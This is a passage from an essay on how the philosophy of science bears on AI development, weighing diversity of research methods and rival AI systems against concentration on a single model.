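| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.2% |

The tenth team on A adds only 1.9 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first team on B adds 6. The tenth team makes a difference only if A is right and the other nine have all failed. Yet a team that wants the best chance of succeeding itself will choose A, which gives it a 14% chance, over B, which gives it 6%. All ten teams therefore choose A, and the community gets the worst result in the table.

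If the probability that A is right were above about 0.88, all ten teams should work on it. Kitcher shows that, for methods with diminishing returns like these, splitting up is more likely to help when there are many researchers, each method responds quickly to effort, and the methods are similarly promising.

Splitting up can also be a mistake if a method achieves little until enough people work on it. In one of Kitcher's formulas, a method with a fraction x of the staff it needs has 3x² − 2x³ of its full chance of success. Suppose each method needs all ten teams, and ten teams on the right one would be sure to succeed. Putting everyone on A then gives a 70% chance of success, while putting seven teams on A and three on the other method gives only 61%. Training a leading language model is closer to this case than to the first, since a developer with a small part of the necessary computing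 power cannot train one at all. A small group can still develop the ideas behind a method cheaply, as neural network researchers did in the 1970s, but may be unable to show what the method can do.

Concentration also does less harm if people can change their minds later. If all ten teams spend the first year on A and fail, the chance that A is right drops from 70% to 20%, and most of them should switch to B. If eight teams work on B and two on A in the second year, the chance of success by the end of that year is 90.2%. A community that split seven and three in the first year and five and five in the second would have the same overall chance, but would be more likely to succeed early. The first community therefore loses time but not its eventual chance of success, provided that someone can still take up B after a year of neglect. That may be hard if the people who understood B have left the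 field, and much easier if AI systems can learn a neglected method quickly.

The assumption that teams on the same method succeed or fail independently also matters. If they all made identical choices, as copies of one AI system might, ten teams on A would have the same 14% chance of success as one team. Moving even one of them to B would raise the chance to 20%. A second method is worth relatively more when the people or machines working on the first are alike.

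### Credit for coming first

Kitcher next imagines a community of egoists who care only about winning a prize for the solution. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method becomes less attractive and some researchers move to the other one. Selfish scientists can therefore divide their work between the two methods better than high-minded ones.

Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that science already works like this. Under the "priority rule", the first person to make a discovery gets all or nearly all of the credit, however close the race was. Strevens thinks the rule suits science because discovering the same thing again brings society little extra benefit. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) explain that, on this view, scientists weigh a programme's chance of success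 against the credit they could expect if it succeeds, so more of them join the most promising programme, but not all.

In the example with ten teams, the correction is slightly too weak. If all ten work on A, each has a 6.25% chance of being first. A team that moved to B alone would have a 6% chance, so none moves. The rule works better with twenty teams. Sixteen choose A and four choose B, giving an 85.7% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 69.2% if all twenty stay on A. The best split, twelve and eight, would give 90.2%. Too many teams stay on A because a team's chance of winning the prize includes cases in which another team would have solved the problem anyway. Extra credit for succeeding with an unpopular method would help. If a success with B earned 1.6 times as much credit, three of the ten teams would choose it.

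In practice, credit also sometimes goes to the wrong people. Rubin and Schneider point out that most of it comes from individual scientists, who credit whoever they associate with a discovery, often the better-known person. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda had published a more general version first. In Rubin and Schneider's simple model, credit can accumulate among well-connected scientists at the expense of others who are equally good, and this can push researchers away from the best division of labour. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, adds that the argument for the priority rule depends on first results being reliable, while the rule discourages researchers from checking them.

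The rule probably affects AI companies less than it affects scientists, because it works by leaving latecomers with nothing. Several companies sell similar language models at the same time, and one that matches the leader a few months later can still earn a great deal. A crowded method therefore keeps much of its appeal, and the company's choice looks more like the original one between a 14% and a 6% chance of success.

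### Giving up on the right answer too early

Teams in these examples know whether they have succeeded, but most research gives weaker signals of success. When a community drops an approach, it stops collecting the evidence that might show the decision was wrong.

Research on stomach ulcers is an example of what a community can miss when most of it pursues one approach. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers. Scientists had good reason to believe Palmer, because his study was the largest and most careful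 they had.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and then tests the philosopher Kevin Zollman's model of this kind of mistake. A group of doctors has an old drug, known to work half the time, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better and shares the results with certain colleagues. They all then update their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Patients who take the old drug provide no new information, so if every doctor loses faith in the new drug, the group gets no more evidence that could change their minds.

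Bad luck can easily make doctors abandon a better new drug. The drug should cure about 501 patients in 1,000, but chance typically shifts the result by about 16 either way. A doctor who is 52% confident in the new drug and sees only 480 cures in 1,000 patients becomes 48% confident and goes back to the old one. If all the doctors see all the results, one misleading batch lowers everyone's confidence. If they form a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, some never see that batch. They keep using the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that rings learned more slowly than fully connected groups but were more often right.

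He concluded that communities need "transient diversity", meaning that researchers should disagree for long enough to test their options properly and then agree. Stubborn researchers can sustain this disagreement, as can poor communication, but the two together may prevent a community from ever agreeing. Wu and O'Connor (2022) also warn, in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, that slow agreement on a successful theory does harm.

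Rosenstock and colleagues tested a much wider range of settings, running the model at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group only 20. The ring helps noticeably only if there are few researchers, they collect little data in each round, and the options are almost equally good. In a related model, where researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, full communication can work better.

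Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to hide data from scientists exactly when data are scarce. A community could instead keep some stubborn or exploratory members, or demand more evidence before it drops a theory. Rosenstock and colleagues do not reject transient diversity itself, which helped in all the models they discuss. Only Zollman's suggestion that scientists should communicate less turned out to be fragile.

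It is hard to tell whether AI research meets the conditions. Few organisations can train a system at the largest scale, and each attempt is expensive and yields a single result, so researchers have little data to go on, much like a small group of doctors. But competing approaches are not always close in merit. A neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest so clearly that a long disagreement about image recognition afterwards would mostly have wasted time.

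### Does diversity beat ability?

Researchers with different methods might also do better by working on the same problem together. Economists Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a theorem about this, which many people cite as proof that diverse groups outperform the best individuals. In Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best. Each problem solver has a fixed way of improving a solution, and stops when it can find nothing better. In a team, each member takes over where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

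- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, at least one kind of solver can improve it.
- One kind of solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Hong and Page consider a pool of solvers drawn at random from the possible kinds, with repeats allowed. They prove that, for some team size and a large enough pool, a randomly chosen team will do better than a team of the same size made up of the pool's highest individual scorers.

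Two weaker problem solvers who think differently can outperform two stronger ones who think alike. Suppose that four possible designs for a machine are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points, and that a solver is equally likely to start from any of them. Anna gets stuck at 80 but reaches 100 from everywhere else, so she averages 95. Ben gets stuck only at 60 and averages 90. Carla gets stuck only at 40 and averages 85. Two people who think exactly like Anna still average 95, because they get stuck in the same place. Ben and Carla together always reach 100, because each can improve on the design where the other gets stuck.

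In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the argument "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. She objects mainly that the assumptions almost contain the conclusion. In a large enough pool, the highest scorers are all copies of the best kind of solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. A large enough random team contains every kind of solver, and by assumption one of them can always improve on any solution short of the best. The theorem therefore compares a team that cannot get stuck with a team of identical solvers who can. In the example, Anna and Ben are the two ablest people, and together they also reach 100 every time. The losing team was weak because its members were identical, and choosing people for ability did no harm when they differed.

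Thompson is right that the theorem cannot justify a university or company in preferring diverse candidates to able ones. Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, but *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication which found that the simulations give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability, though diversity may sometimes do so.

The criticism has less force for AI because a company can run ten thousand copies of its best model, whereas no employer can hire ten identical people. These copies come close to the team that loses in the theorem, although the random choice of words makes them differ a little, so they will not always get stuck in the same place. Even so, adding a somewhat weaker model could help more than adding another copy of the best one, but only if the weaker model gets stuck in different places. Developers have to measure whether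 it does, since the theorem assumes it.

### Teams of different AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply this body of work to AI. They accept that models like today's might eventually surpass people at everything, but think developers are taking the wrong approach. Companies build one model at a time, benchmarks rank models one at a time, and safety researchers mostly worry about one powerful agent. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the deepest discoveries to come from groups of AI agents that reason differently.

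Singer and Garzino Demo expect groups that pursue several approaches to search more widely and to keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, as the few believers in the bacterial theory of ulcers did. Some members of a group can also be careful while others are bold, a combination that is hard for one researcher to achieve. They use this last point to answer critics who argue that a language model trained on everything written by the late nineteenth century would have predicted that powered flight was impossible, as most experts did. They reply that the Wright brothers worked in a community where most people were cautious and a few took long shots. A group of models could have the same mixture, with some instructed to be contrary and others to check the contrary models' output.

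Singer and Garzino Demo think that having one model play several roles, for example by proposing a plan and then criticising it, helps but is not enough to replace pursuing several approaches. The critic has the same learned parameters as the planner, so if the training data left out a certain chemical interaction, the model will probably miss it in both roles. They make a similar objection to "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of one large network. Developers train these parts together to reduce a single overall error, so the parts tend to miss the same things. The parts also divide up the work and do not check each other's.

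A developer can make AI agents differ in three ways. It can increase the randomness in a model's choice of words, so that some copies try less likely ideas. It can give copies different perspectives, such as those of an economist and a political theorist. It can also use models with different training data or designs. Errors probably overlap least between models of different designs. For example, a transformer might make an error that a system combining neural networks with formal logic would avoid.

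They also write that different perspectives can deliver the benefits of diversity with only one underlying model, which is in some tension with this claim. The two claims are consistent if they concern different mistakes. Telling a model to think like an economist may lead it to use relevant knowledge it had overlooked, but no instruction can supply knowledge it never acquired. A single model in several roles may therefore be good at catching its oversights but bad at noticing gaps in its knowledge.

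Singer and Garzino Demo argue mainly by analogy with human science, and rely on Hong and Page's theorem for more than it can support. They are also optimistic about how practical diversity is. AI agents do not quarrel or resent one another, so a mixed team avoids some of the trouble that diversity causes among people. Running existing models side by side is also cheap. But training a second leading model of a different design, which they think provides the deepest kind of diversity, is very expensive.

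### One adviser for a whole science

Scientists increasingly take advice from AI systems, which could make their methods more alike. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of two kinds of scientific monoculture. In a monoculture of knowers, the people doing science have similar backgrounds and points of view. In a monoculture of knowing, they use similar methods, especially quantitative ones that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett think the second could produce an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis but consider only those that their tools handle well. This can happen even if scientists don't consciously defer to the tools, because the designers decide which sources a tool searches and how it ranks the results, and users may never notice those choices.

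*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models this worry with a simulation of 100 researchers working on a problem made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular statistical method or laboratory animal. A research strategy is a full set of answers, and each has a score. An AI system can advise on ten of the decisions. Each researcher has the expertise to explore only some of the 20.

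In each round a researcher does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% in the main runs, copy the whole strategy of the most successful colleague in his or her network.
- Ask the AI system for advice, at a rate that Fazelpour and colleagues varied.
- Change one decision at random within his or her own expertise.

Researchers keep a change only if it raises their score, but a failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

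The first AI system advised everyone to copy the ten AI-related decisions of whoever currently had the best score. This reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions pairs of researchers differed on over the whole run. When the ten AI-related decisions were largely separable from the other ten, the advice improved the community's final score, especially if researchers asked for it only occasionally or moderately often. When the two sets were more interdependent, the benefit was negligible at best, and frequent use left the community worse off than it would have been without AI.

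When decisions are entangled, good advice for one laboratory can be bad advice for another. For example, the leading laboratory might test drugs on mice and use software that works well only with mouse data. A laboratory that works with zebrafish would try the software on its recommendation, find it worse and lose a round it could have spent exploring. Advice is useful when decisions are separable, but it can still draw everyone to the same fairly good strategy before anyone finds a better one. The loss of diversity was therefore not always harmful, since on separable problems it often meant that researchers were agreeing on something good.

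The effect of the uniform advice also depended on expertise. Communities whose members could each explore only five decisions ended with a small benefit from it. When members could explore fifteen, the advice still brought early gains, but these often turned into losses. If this holds outside the simulation, a strong research community has more to lose from a shared adviser than a weak one, and may not notice at first because its early results improve.

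Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the system copied a randomly chosen researcher from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader. This worked well on fully separable problems but did not help on entangled ones, since it only varied which unsuitable advice each researcher received. In the other, the system used each researcher's whole strategy to recommend the single change that would improve it most. Tailored advice helped in a much wider range of conditions, including those where uniform advice did harm. At low rates of use, it also kept diversity at about the level of a community without AI, or slightly above. Random advice was slightly better only when the two halves of the problem were completely separate. Tailored advice worked even better when researchers spent more of their own effort on the decisions the AI could not help with.

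The tailored system probably did better in the comparison than it would in practice, because it knew each researcher's strategy completely and could predict the exact effect of any change. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same. Real laboratories, however, rarely write down everything that matters about their work. The simulated researchers could also recognise bad advice at once, whereas real ones might follow it for years, so unsuitable advice could do more harm than it did in the simulation. The result supports Messeri and Crockett's worry about monocultures of knowing under certain conditions, but it provides little evidence about monocultures of knowers, because the simulated researchers have no backgrounds or beliefs.

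### Several methods do not require several developers

The tailored adviser in this simulation is a single AI system serving a whole community, yet it preserved more variety than many people would expect. In the other results too, the variety of methods does not depend on the number of organisations. In the example with ten teams, a seven–three split gives a 70% chance of success whether the teams belong to ten companies or to one ministry. Kitcher poses the problem from the position of a single ruler, and Rubin and Schneider note that Strevens also defends the priority rule from the perspective of a central planner. One planner could create the conditions of Zollman's ring by keeping its teams from seeing each other's early results. It could also fund the different kinds of model that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend.

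Having several developers does not guarantee several methods. Ten independent companies that each want the best chance of success will all choose the method that looks most likely to work, much as today's leading developers have nearly all chosen language models. These arguments support spreading effort over several research programmes when the evidence is uncertain, but they do not by themselves count against a single development project that would actually pursue several programmes.

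The case for separate developers also depends on the claim that a single planner would choose badly. Kitcher's ruler has "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories, which no real planner has. A planner who wrongly believed that A had a 95% chance of being right would put all ten teams on it and reduce the chance of success from 70% to 62.5%. In the 1960s, American neural network researchers depended on a few funders, the largest of which preferred symbolic AI. Singer and Garzino Demo describe the same danger within a team, where a cautious agent in charge might stop a wild idea before anyone had developed it.

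Having several funders protects against this only if they judge differently. Ten funders who read the same papers and consult the same AI system could all overrate A. A single planner could reduce the danger by reserving some money for teams whose methods it expects to fail, as some government programmes with competing methods have in effect done. But the planner would have to keep funding those teams after its favoured method began to succeed, when the temptation to move their money would be strongest.

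## What follows when capable systems disagree

A planner who funded several methods could end up with several capable systems that contradict one another. Suppose a health ministry asks them whether a new drug damages the liver, and gets a yes from one and a no from another. People could take this as a reason to rely on the best system alone or to keep them all.

The argument for dominance has three premises:

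1. Contradictory answers to the same question cannot all be right.
2. Whoever has to act needs one answer, since the ministry must either approve the drug or refuse it.
3. One system is more reliable than the others.

The ministry should therefore let the most reliable system decide. Supporters of centralisation can add that the other systems then have no effect on the decision, so nobody needs to pay for them.

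The argument for keeping rivals starts from the same fact:

1. When two systems contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.
2. A ministry that consulted only one system would have no sign of the error.
3. Such a sign is worth more than a second system costs.

The ministry should therefore keep the second system, even if it is the weaker one.

Under the second argument, the ministry can still follow the best system's advice. The dispute is over the first argument's further claim that weaker systems make no difference. Both arguments concern only advice. There is a separate danger if rival projects can each act on their own system's answer, because one mistaken project could then do harm alone.

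### What a weaker system adds

Imagine a set of yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. System A is right 90% of the time and system B 80%. Their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong than at other times. Over 1,000 questions, the average result is:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 180 |
| A wrong | 80 | 20 |

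The systems agree on 740 questions, and their shared answer is right on 720 of them, or 97%. They disagree on 260, and A is right on 180 of these, or 69%. A ministry that has to answer at once should use A's answer whether or not B agrees, so to that extent the argument for dominance is correct. But with A alone, the ministry would be 90% confident in every answer. With B as well, it can be 97% confident when the systems agree and only 69% confident in A's answer when they disagree.

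That knowledge is useful if the ministry has time to order laboratory tests. Testing the 260 disputed questions would find 80 of A's 100 errors, while testing 260 questions picked at random would find about 26.

B's warnings become less useful as the gap in accuracy between A and B grows. If A is right 99% of the time and B still only 80%, A is right in 96% of their disagreements, so nearly all of B's warnings are false alarms.

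| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | A right when they disagree | Tests needed to find one of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 260 | 69% | 3 |
| 99% | 80% | 206 | 96% | 26 |
| 99% | 95% | 59 | 84% | 6 |
| 99% | 99% | 20 | 50% | 2 |

Running twenty-six tests to find one error may be worthwhile for a drug that millions of people will take, but not for spelling corrections. The false alarms come from the gap in ability between the systems. If B improves along with A, its warnings stay accurate, although there are fewer errors left to find.

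Weaker systems can also change the decision. Suppose that one drug in ten damages the liver, and that for a certain drug A, the better system, answers yes while B answers no. Among 1,000 drugs, this combination would occur for 18 of the 100 harmful ones and 72 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that the drug is harmful is therefore 18 in 90, or 20%, compared with 50% based on A's answer alone.

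Several weak systems can also outweigh a strong one. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, A's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and the answer of a system that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1. If two such systems both contradict A, the odds are 16 to 9 against A, so it has a 36% chance of being right. It would take four of them to outweigh a system that is right 99% of the time.

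All these figures assume that the systems' errors are independent. If B made every mistake that A made and some more of its own, comparing the two would never reveal an error in A. Today's systems share many of their errors, so a second system is worth less than the tables suggest.

### How anyone could know which system is better

The argument for dominance works only if someone knows which system is more reliable. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, studies a similar problem about people. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and think they are equally good at it. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that she was right. After many disagreements, she would be almost certain that she was the better judge, without having learned the result of a single race. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should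 give her friend's verdict the same weight as her own, a position known as the equal weight view.

Elga extends the rule to judges of unequal ability. After a disagreement, a person's confidence in being right should equal the chance they would have given beforehand of being right in such a disagreement, setting aside any reasoning about the disputed question. The 69% figure for system A is such a chance, because it comes from the systems' general accuracy and would be the same for any question in the set.

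If the horse-race argument is right, comparing two systems' answers cannot show which is better. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A might be right 90% of the time and B 80%, or the reverse. Adding a third system can show which is better, provided that all three do better than chance and make independent errors. Under these conditions, the share of questions on which two systems agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are their accuracies. Three systems give three such equations. If the differences are 0.48 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.36 for B and C, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 80%.

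Comparing how often rival systems agree can help establish which one to follow, even if nobody knows the right answers. Shared errors make this method unreliable. If two of three systems tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree with each other more often, and the third would look less accurate than it is.

People usually judge reliability by track record. In Christensen (2007), *Epistemology of Disagreement*, two weather forecasters have the same data and equally good records, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks each should move towards the other. Forecasters find out within a day whether it rained. Nobody has a comparable record for predicting the effects of a pension reform over forty years, so people have to extrapolate from questions they can check to those they can't. This works only if the same skills matter for both, and the best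 system at competition mathematics may not be the best at foreign policy.

Christensen also describes a check that doesn't require knowing the answer. Two friends with equal records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads arrive at shares of $43 and $45, and neither has any reason to favour their own figure. But if one arrives at $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reject it, because the rule that a share cannot exceed the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. People can sometimes catch errors in the same way when a system is much better than they are. Elga would normally adopt his weather forecaster's opinion, but not if she predicted a rain of eggplants. He adds that even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain that an adviser is perfect.

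Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence gives a hypothesis a 30% chance of being true, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, once they learn each other's estimates, it is reasonable for both to settle on 80%. Kelly thinks averaging two misreadings is not enough to make a belief rational. On his "total evidence view", people should weigh the original evidence as well as the fact that others have read it differently. A mathematician with a sound proof should become less confident if one colleague after another rejects it, but the proof still counts for much more than one opinion among several. As the number of independent judges grows, their opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

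Much of this dispute does not affect a ministry, because it has no verdict of its own to defend. But if Kelly is right, it should ask the systems for their reasons as well as their answers. If a system supplies a mathematical proof and a checker such as Lean accepts it, which system is usually better no longer matters. When nobody can follow or check the reasons, the ministry has only the verdicts and the track records, and Kelly's advice is close to Elga's.

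Philosophers have not agreed on how to handle disagreement either. The equal weight view holds that we should give our peers' opinions as much weight as our own. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts this view has to lose some confidence in it, because equally qualified philosophers reject it.

### Mill on infallibility

A ministry can follow the system with the best record without removing the systems that might prove it wrong. John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction for opinions in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. He then considered the objection that governments also impose taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, so a government that suppresses an opinion it sincerely thinks harmful assumes no more infallibility than it does in those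 cases.

Mill argued that suppressing an opinion assumes much more infallibility than acting on one. People may trust an opinion that nobody has refuted despite having every chance to, but they lose their reason for trusting it if they prevent anyone from refuting it. We can rely on human judgement, he wrote, "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Physicists kept questioning it, and in the twentieth century Einstein's theory replaced it as the best account of gravity, although engineers still use Newton's equations for most purposes.

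Under Mill's distinction, the ministry may follow system A every day but has a reason not to close the others. However, a funder who stops paying for a rival does not silence anyone, and Mill was not asking governments to pay for every dissenting opinion. The difference between withdrawing money and silencing matters less for AI than for books, because a dissenter in 1859 needed only a printer, while a rival AI system may need billions of dollars' worth of chips. Withdrawing the money can then have much the same effect as a ban. The case for paying depends on the value of the rival's warnings, and therefore on how good the rival is.

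Mill also assumed that people can correct one another through experience and discussion. If one system became so capable that its critics could no longer tell its mistakes from its insights, they would still be free to challenge it, but would rarely be justified in doing so. Only a rival of similar ability could provide the correction that Mill expected from open debate.

### Facts, methods and values

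Contradictory answers to a factual question, such as whether a drug damages the liver, cannot all be right. But many factual disagreements are not contradictions. If one forecaster gives a 55% chance of rain and another gives 45%, that day's weather will not prove either of them wrong.

Disagreements about method are harder to judge. Christensen imagines two doctors who share all the evidence about a gravely ill patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and is 65% confident in the simpler theory. The second cares more about fit and is 35% confident in the simpler theory. The theories call for different treatments, and the treatment for the simpler theory is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks that the first doctor cannot call the colleague's method equally rational and prescribe the painful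 treatment anyway. The doctor must either find fault with the colleague's method or move towards the colleague's opinion.

A dispute of this kind partly becomes a factual question about which method more often leads to the truth, and past cases can help answer it. The patient can have only one treatment, but a research community can try two methods at once, so the premise that action needs a single answer fails for much of research. In the earlier example with ten teams, the best plan assigned three of them to a method that was probably wrong.

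Disagreement about values can remain after every question of fact and method is settled. Two systems might agree that a drug adds four months of life and causes constant nausea but still give opposite advice about taking it. A track record can show which is more reliable only if people first agree on what counts as success.

Elga describes the difficulty through two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set aside her views on all these subjects, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability. People who tried to rank AI systems on moral questions would be in the same position. Many would probably rank whichever system shared their outlook highest, so a country divided over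 abortion could not agree on which system to trust about it.

### Would perfect reasoners agree?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement about facts between rational people. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities, receive different evidence and update by Bayes's rule. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if neither person has revealed their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

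For example, someone picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random, and Dana and Eli want to know whether it is one of the two end numbers, 1 or 4. Both know that Dana will learn only whether the number is above 2, and that Eli will learn only whether it is 4. The number is 1.

- Dana knows that the number is 1 or 2, and announces a probability of 1/2.
- Eli knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and announces 1/3.
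- Dana can now tell that it is not 4. She knew this already, so she repeats 1/2.
- Eli reasons that if the number were 3, Dana would have worked that out from his announcement and changed her answer to 0. It must therefore be 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2.

The theorem requires both people to reason perfectly and to start from the same prior. The second condition excludes many ordinary disagreements. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who began at 50% moves to 75%, and someone who began at 90% moves to 96%. Both have applied Bayes's rule correctly, each knows the other's number, and they still disagree. Five independent pieces of such evidence would bring them to 99.6% and 99.95%, a difference that hardly ever matters. Priors matter more when evidence is scarce, as it is for the effects of a technology that nobody has built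 yet.

Two AI systems with different designs or training data may have something like different priors. If what Kelly calls the uniqueness thesis is true, a body of evidence justifies exactly one degree of confidence in any proposition, so perfectly rational systems would all have the same prior. Christensen assumes something like this thesis for most of his argument. Kelly rejects it, and notes that it is too strict even for most Bayesians who want to limit which priors are rational. If Kelly is right, two perfectly rational systems could share all their evidence and still disagree. If their answers contradicted each other, one would be false, but the disagreement would not prove that either system had reasoned badly.

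### Whether AI systems are converging

Some AI researchers have looked for convergence inside the systems. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different networks increasingly represent the world alike. As vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in one kind of model more closely match those in the other, although vision models learn from pictures and language models from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and compare it to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

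Later studies dispute how far the convergence goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores, which can rise with model size even without any real match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used random shuffling to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, and that correcting for it removed most of the growth in overall similarity. Larger models still agreed more about which items are closest to one another, but not about the distances between them. A metro diagram and a street map are alike in roughly this way, since both show which stations are neighbours but only the street map shows how far apart they are.

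Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the wider trend, because of how it treats the highest score among a network's many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Models trained on the same public text could also become more alike by learning the same mistakes. A second system becomes less useful for catching errors whether the models converge on the truth or on shared mistakes, but only in the first case are there fewer errors to catch. Researchers cannot tell which is happening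 from the models' similarity alone, so they have to compare the models' answers with the world.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, expect the opposite. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry. They point to disputes that more education, information and time have not ended. In their view, diverse societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, without agreement on basic values.

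Leibo and colleagues extend this to questions of fact, because standards of evidence differ between cultures. They cite research showing that people rely on inherited practices without understanding why these work, but this is weak support for their claim about facts. A community may know how to prepare a poisonous root without knowing the chemistry, but the prepared root is still either safe to eat or not. They also separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and their case is much stronger for the second kind.

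Leibo and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on any view of truth. A single system that serves everyone has to behave acceptably in the strictest setting, so it becomes bland. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant. They therefore favour many specialised systems, which different communities could adapt and several overlapping authorities would oversee. The example supports having different rules for different settings more clearly than it supports having different systems, since one underlying model can follow different instructions in each setting.

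Huh and colleagues could be right about representations while Leibo and colleagues are right about values. Two systems might share an accurate picture of the world and still give opposite advice about what to do.

### Several values in one system

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways a single model could reflect people's different values. People in a country might disagree, for example, about whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, with 60% saying yes.

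- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a perspective that the user chooses, such as Catholic teaching or utilitarianism.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it answers yes 60% of the time.

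An Overton pluralistic model suits people who want advice, but it can give a fringe view more standing than it deserves. A steerable model suits people who want a model that fits their outlook, but it can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model suits researchers who simulate opinion polls, but it repeats harmful opinions as often as people express them. The usual training on people's ratings isn't designed to produce any of these models. It fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise, and Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that it makes models less representative of the range of opinion.

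A single system can offer a variety of values, but somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable and which perspectives a user may choose. If there is only one system, whoever controls it decides this for everybody. People who object to one developer's decision can use another system when there are several, unless every developer has decided the same way.

None of the three models would settle what the law should be. A parliament has to pass one law, so here action does need a single answer. But a vote can supply it, and people accept the result because they accept the procedure, even if they do not think the majority is the most reliable judge.

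### When majority verdicts contradict one another

The ministry could also let its systems vote. Suppose that it must approve a drug if, and only if, the drug is both effective and safe, and that three systems judge it as follows:

| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
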